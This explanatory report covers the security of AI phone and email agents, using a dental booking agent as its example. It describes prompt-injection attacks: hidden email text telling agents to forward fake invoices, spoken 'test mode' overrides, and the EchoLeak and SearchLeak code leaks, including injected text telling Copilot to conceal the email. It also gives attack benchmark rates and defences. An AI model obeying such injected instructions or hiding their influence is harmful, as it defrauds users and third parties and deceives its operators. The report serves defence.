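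An agent that accepts the displayed phone number as proof of identity makes impersonation easier, because callers can spoof numbers. Even an accurate number identifies only the line, and a patient's teenage son or former husband may have access to the same phone.

Cloned voices mainly threaten systems that use the voice as a password. In a 2023 test, the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to get past the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account. The booking agent doesn't compare voices, so a caller pretending to be the dentist would gain little by copying the dentist's voice. The copy becomes useful if the agent puts the call through to a receptionist who knows the dentist.

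### Triggering an action

Criminals have begun to send instructions meant for email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails appeared to come from the target company's own founders or chief executive, carried false invoices for about $88,000, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Invisible text instructed any AI agent reading the message to forward it, with the invoice, to what looked like the company's accounts payable address. A clerk might then have paid the invoice because it had arrived through a familiar route.

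The campaign was real, but Trent reports no successful theft. Sublime also tested the message on several AI models. Some left the hidden text out of their responses, some included it in a summary, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers another real campaign, found by the security firm Barracuda, in which each email targeted both a person and that person's AI assistant. Barracuda didn't say how large the campaign was.

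Most of the hidden instructions that criminals send are aimed at AI security filters rather than agents. In June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real attacks tried to make these filters pass a malicious email as harmless. A researcher who had seen dozens of attempts to fool filters with hidden text told IT Brew, "We did not see it work." Invisible characters don't always indicate prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used them to split words such as "funding" so that ordinary filters wouldn't recognise them. The evidence supports taking attacks on agents seriously, but it doesn't show that many have succeeded.

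A caller can also try to give the agent new instructions aloud, for example by claiming to be a technician who needs it to enter a test mode. Security testers distinguish direct attacks, in which the person talking to the model tries to override its rules, from indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive in material the model looks up. An attack during a live call is closer to the direct kind, while one left in a voicemail that the agent later reads as a transcript is closer to the indirect kind and may be much more likely to succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for indirect ones. These figures come from OpenAI's tests and don't establish how often such attacks would succeed against a phone agent.

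Commands that people can't hear are less of a worry. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University used ultrasound to command voice assistants, but phone lines don't carry those frequencies.

### Taking over accounts

Agents are usually given an inbox to receive login codes, which becomes dangerous when the inbox also accepts mail from the public. A stranger can request a password reset for one of the agent's accounts and then email the agent to ask for the link. Because the stranger controls when the reset arrives, they can also write the message that the agent reads next.

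This combination is hypothetical, but researchers have shown that an AI assistant can leak security codes. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw that let a link to a genuine Microsoft address pass instructions to Copilot. After one click, Copilot searched the user's mailbox and sent out an email's subject line, which could contain a security code. The attack could also expose password-reset links. The Next Web reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw and called it critical, though its standard severity score was a medium 6.5. The attack required a person to click the link, but an agent that opens links in its own mail could trigger it without one.

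Some suppliers deliberately combine both kinds of mail. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes a service launched in November 2026 whose inboxes can receive codes and reply to anyone. MachineMail scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. That is better than no check, but the EchoLeak email got past a filter Microsoft had built for the same purpose.

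The next customer to rent a phone number may receive login codes meant for the previous one. Lee and Narayanan at Princeton examined 259 numbers that US mobile carriers were offering to new customers in 2020 and found that 171 were still linked to accounts on popular websites. If the dental practice gives up its agent's number before removing it from the scheduling software, a stranger who got the number could reset the password and reach every patient's record.

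### Running up charges

An agent that returns missed calls, one of the uses AgentPhone suggests, could fall for a one-ring scam, also called wangiri. The fraudster calls from a foreign number that is expensive to call, hangs up after one ring, and takes a share of the charges when the victim calls back. The FCC warned Americans about waves of these calls in 2019. People learn to ignore them, but an agent told to return every missed call will keep running up charges until someone changes its instructions.

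Incoming calls cost money too if the platform charges by the minute. Suppose, with invented figures, that it charges 10 cents a minute and lets the agent take ten calls at once. Ten callers who kept the agent talking for 24 hours would cost the practice 10 × 1,440 minutes × $0.10 = $1,440. The callers could be AI agents, which can keep talking all day. Attackers would usually need a grudge to do this, unless they received a share of the call charges. Fraudsters have done that with toll-free numbers, whose owners pay for the calls they receive, and in 2020 the FCC began phasing out some of the fees that made it profitable. These frauds have hit people and ordinary businesses, but their use against AI agents is so far only a reasonable prediction.

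### Blocking the line

In 2013 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned of extortionists who demanded payment of a supposed debt and flooded the victim's phone lines with calls if they weren't paid. Some victims were the administrative offices of emergency services. In 2016 a web link that made iPhones repeatedly dial 911 disrupted emergency lines in Arizona.

A cheap phone agent is much easier to block. On a plan like Bland AI's, which has a single line and a daily cap on texts, one person can keep every patient from getting through by keeping the agent talking, or stop it from replying to anyone else by texting it until it reaches the cap.

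An attacker could also use a platform's own safeguards to shut down an email agent. If someone emailed the agent using a few hundred invented sender addresses and the agent answered each message, the replies could exceed Nylas' limit on mail to nonexistent addresses, and Nylas would stop the practice's email. The practice can prevent much of this by not replying to messages that fail the domain checks. There seems to be no public case of this attack on an AI agent.

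### How often current models resist

Much of the public evidence comes from competitions in which people try to trick AI agents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 tries. Some kinds of attack worked across several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A criminal who finds such an attack can therefore email it to many agents without knowing which model each one runs.

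The security firm Gray Swan also produces benchmarks, in which the attacker gets repeated tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older benchmark, and The Decoder later reported results for Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Model | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, per attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Public competition, per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
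| Gray Swan, very strong attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten, 63% after 100 |
| Gray Swan, indirect attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% after 15 tries |
| Gray Swan, indirect attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 tries |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% on average |

The rates aren't comparable across tests. Claude Opus 4.5 looks nine times as vulnerable in one test as in another because the attacks were stronger. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, not 63%. Repeated attacks evidently keep failing in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an operator should test the agent on its actual tasks rather than rely on an average.

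Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model runs in the company's own software. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust up to that point on an external benchmark of indirect attacks.

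A low success rate still matters when emails are nearly free to send. Suppose a software firm runs the same booking agent for 1,000 dentists, and a fraudster sends each agent 15 malicious emails. If the 2% rate applied here, about 20 practices would lose something. The rate could be lower because most criminals are less skilled than professional testers and the firm may add its own safeguards. It could also be higher if the firm uses a cheaper model.

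Gray Swan's tests include attempts to steal or destroy data, take over systems and trigger payments, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system from the model developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest to attack agents as companies deploy them. The results should be more useful to operators than tests of a model alone, because the contest will also test the surrounding software.

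### Separate addresses and limited powers

No model resists every attack, so the practice should assume that someone will eventually fool the agent, and should limit the damage in advance. The easiest precaution is to use a separate inbox and phone number for each purpose. Patients can use public ones, while login codes go to unpublished ones that the booking agent can't access.

Sending codes to a separate, private email address prevents most attempts to steal them from the agent, provided that a person or a separate program handles them. If the same agent reads both inboxes, an instruction in the public one can still make it fetch a code from the private one. The private address may also leak, so its inbox should accept mail only from the services the practice uses.

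The operator next has to decide what an unverified sender can get the agent to do. A stranger can reasonably ask the booking agent for opening hours or a free slot, or leave a message. No patient needs the whole appointment list, so the scheduling software should release only one patient's details at a time, after an identity check. A rule in the agent's instructions is weaker, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it.

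The developer Considus describes a similar approach in *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), an account of a tool that connects AI assistants to Proton mailboxes. Considus removed some risky functions altogether instead of guarding them, and the tool blocks some recipients depending on where their address appeared. The practice could let its agent write only to the person who contacted it or to an address already in that patient's file. A looser rule allowing any address at the practice's own domain would not stop attacks like the October invoice fraud, in which the attacker asked the agent to forward the message inside the company.

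Barracuda recommends removing invisible text before an agent sees a message. This is worth doing because it takes little effort, but *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an attack that used no invisible text. Trusting familiar senders also has limits. The email Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, and messages from a thief who breaks into a patient's mailbox will also look familiar.

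### Confirming through a second channel

When a caller asks for something that could harm a patient, the agent can verify the request using contact details the practice already has. If someone wants to cancel an appointment, the agent could text a code to the number in the patient's file and ask the caller to read it back. A date of birth is a much weaker check, since relatives know it and thieves can buy it. Before changing a supplier's bank details, a member of staff should call the supplier on a number from an old invoice, never one given in the request.

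Checking a request through the phone number on file fails if the attacker has the patient's phone or has already persuaded the agent to change the number. Changing a contact detail should require confirmation from the old one, or a visit to the practice if the patient has lost access to it. Staff who have to approve 40 requests a day are also likely to stop checking them, so the practice could leave routine bookings to the agent and ask a person to approve only payments, bulk messages and the release of records.

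### The proposed call-back check of caller ID

Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Caller ID Verification In Heterogeneous Telecommunication Networks*, propose automating another familiar precaution, which is to hang up and call the displayed number. Phone companies would carry out the check before the phone rings:

1. The caller's phone company marks the call as supporting the check.
2. The receiving phone company holds the call and places a very short second call to the displayed number. The last four digits of this second call's caller ID are a random code.
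3. If the caller really holds the displayed number, the caller's phone company receives the code and sends the same four digits back as keypad tones in the original call.
4. If the digits match, the phone rings and shows the number as verified. If not, the receiving company can reject the call, send it to voicemail or add a warning.

Someone who spoofs a patient's number never receives the code and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Unlike STIR/SHAKEN, the check doesn't need certificates or a central authority, and it can work across older phone networks. Hao and colleagues expect the main delay to be the half second it takes to send four tones.

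The result would be useful to a booking agent, which could let a verified caller move an appointment after a few questions and ask an unverified one for a texted code. But the agent shouldn't assume that a verified caller is the patient. A fraudster calling from a rented number without disguising it will pass, and so will a patient's teenage son using the family phone. The check also wouldn't stop a thief who had moved the patient's number to another SIM card, because the draft assumes that attackers can't intercept calls.

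Attackers can avoid the check by using a phone company that doesn't support it, so their calls go through as unverified. As long as few companies take part, most honest patients will be unverified too, and the agent can't turn them all away. Hao and colleagues would let some lines opt out, such as a restaurant's reservation line, which is much like a dentist's. Opting out may be sensible for a line that only handles bookings, but not for one whose agent can open patient records.

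The check could complicate the practice's own calls. If its agent displays the main office number but calls through another carrier, someone has to route the short verification call back to the system that made the original call. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing, and it will expire on 19 December 2026 unless renewed.

### Inbound limits, spending caps and records

A limit on incoming calls protects against floods and long, expensive conversations. Booking calls are short, so the practice could end calls from unknown numbers after ten minutes and accept only three an hour from each number. Someone who can spoof thousands of numbers will get around the hourly limit. The practice could keep one line free for numbers in its patient files, but it would need a plan that handles more than one call at a time. Strict limits can also block a patient in severe pain, who may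 well call four times in an hour, so blocked callers should reach voicemail or a receptionist.

A spending cap limits the loss when the other controls fail. The practice has no reason to call foreign or premium-rate numbers, so blocking those calls prevents the one-ring scam without affecting patients. A daily budget is harder to set, because the agent stops answering when the budget runs out, and an attacker could use it up deliberately to cause an outage. Separate budgets for incoming and outgoing calls would help, as would alerting a person when the agent has spent half of either one.

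Records don't prevent attacks by themselves, but without them the practice may never learn that someone attacked its agent. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, so the user couldn't tell from the answer that the email had influenced it. Alongside its log of the agent's actions, the platform should keep each original message, including any text a mail program wouldn't show. The practice can then check whether the agent did anything that no patient had asked for. Trent also suggests regularly sending the agent harmless test messages with known injection patterns to confirm that it doesn't act on them, though passing these tests doesn't show that the agent would resist new kinds of attack.

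### Who answers when a hijacked agent causes harm

Suppose an attacker gets the booking agent to email patients from the practice's real address and ask them to pay a deposit into a new bank account. The attacker is clearly responsible but may be impossible to find. The patients who paid will try to recover their money from the practice, and the practice will try to recover it from its platform provider.

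US courts have dealt with a similar problem when a hacker took over someone's email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker in one car dealer's mailbox sent false payment instructions to another dealer, which wired the hacker about $736,000. A federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which dealer had been in a better position to prevent the loss. If courts treated hijacked agents the same way, the practice would have a weak case, because the email came from its real address and its patients had little reason to doubt it.

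By the same reasoning, responsibility often lies with the platform rather than the practice. Only Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, and only OpenAI could fix ShadowLeak. If an attacker exploits a weakness in software that serves 1,000 dentists, no single dentist can repair it. But if the practice let its agent email every patient when the agent only needed to answer them one by one, the practice made the damage worse. A fair contract would divide losses accordingly, but a small customer usually has to accept the platform's terms, which may exclude most of the platform's liability.

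The platform or the practice might argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack. That defence was plausible in 2023 but is much less so after EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and a criminal campaign aimed at email agents. No US court appears to have decided who pays when prompt injection makes an agent harm a third party, so this is a prediction based on older cases.

### Whether anyone must report it

No general US law requires an operator to report that someone has hijacked its agent. Any duty to report depends mostly on whether personal data leaked. A dental practice that bills insurers electronically normally falls under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. If its agent emails tomorrow's appointment list to a stranger, the practice must notify the patients within 60 days of discovering the breach, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It must also report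 the breach to the federal health department. A platform that handles patient data for the practice must notify the practice of a breach. In the EU, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator.

If the hijacked agent instead called 500 strangers with a scam message and leaked nothing, these rules wouldn't apply. Other customers on the same platform would be vulnerable to the same attack and might not hear about it. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak became public because security researchers found them and chose to publish after the fixes. A criminal who finds such a flaw won't publish it, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing attack on its agent.

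Platforms could close much of this gap through their contracts. Operators would have to report a suspected hijacking to the platform within 24 hours, the same deadline phone companies have for answering a traceback request. The platform would then warn its other customers and pass the attacker's numbers and addresses to the carriers and mail hosts involved. Operators will report more readily if the platform doesn't automatically suspend them for doing so.
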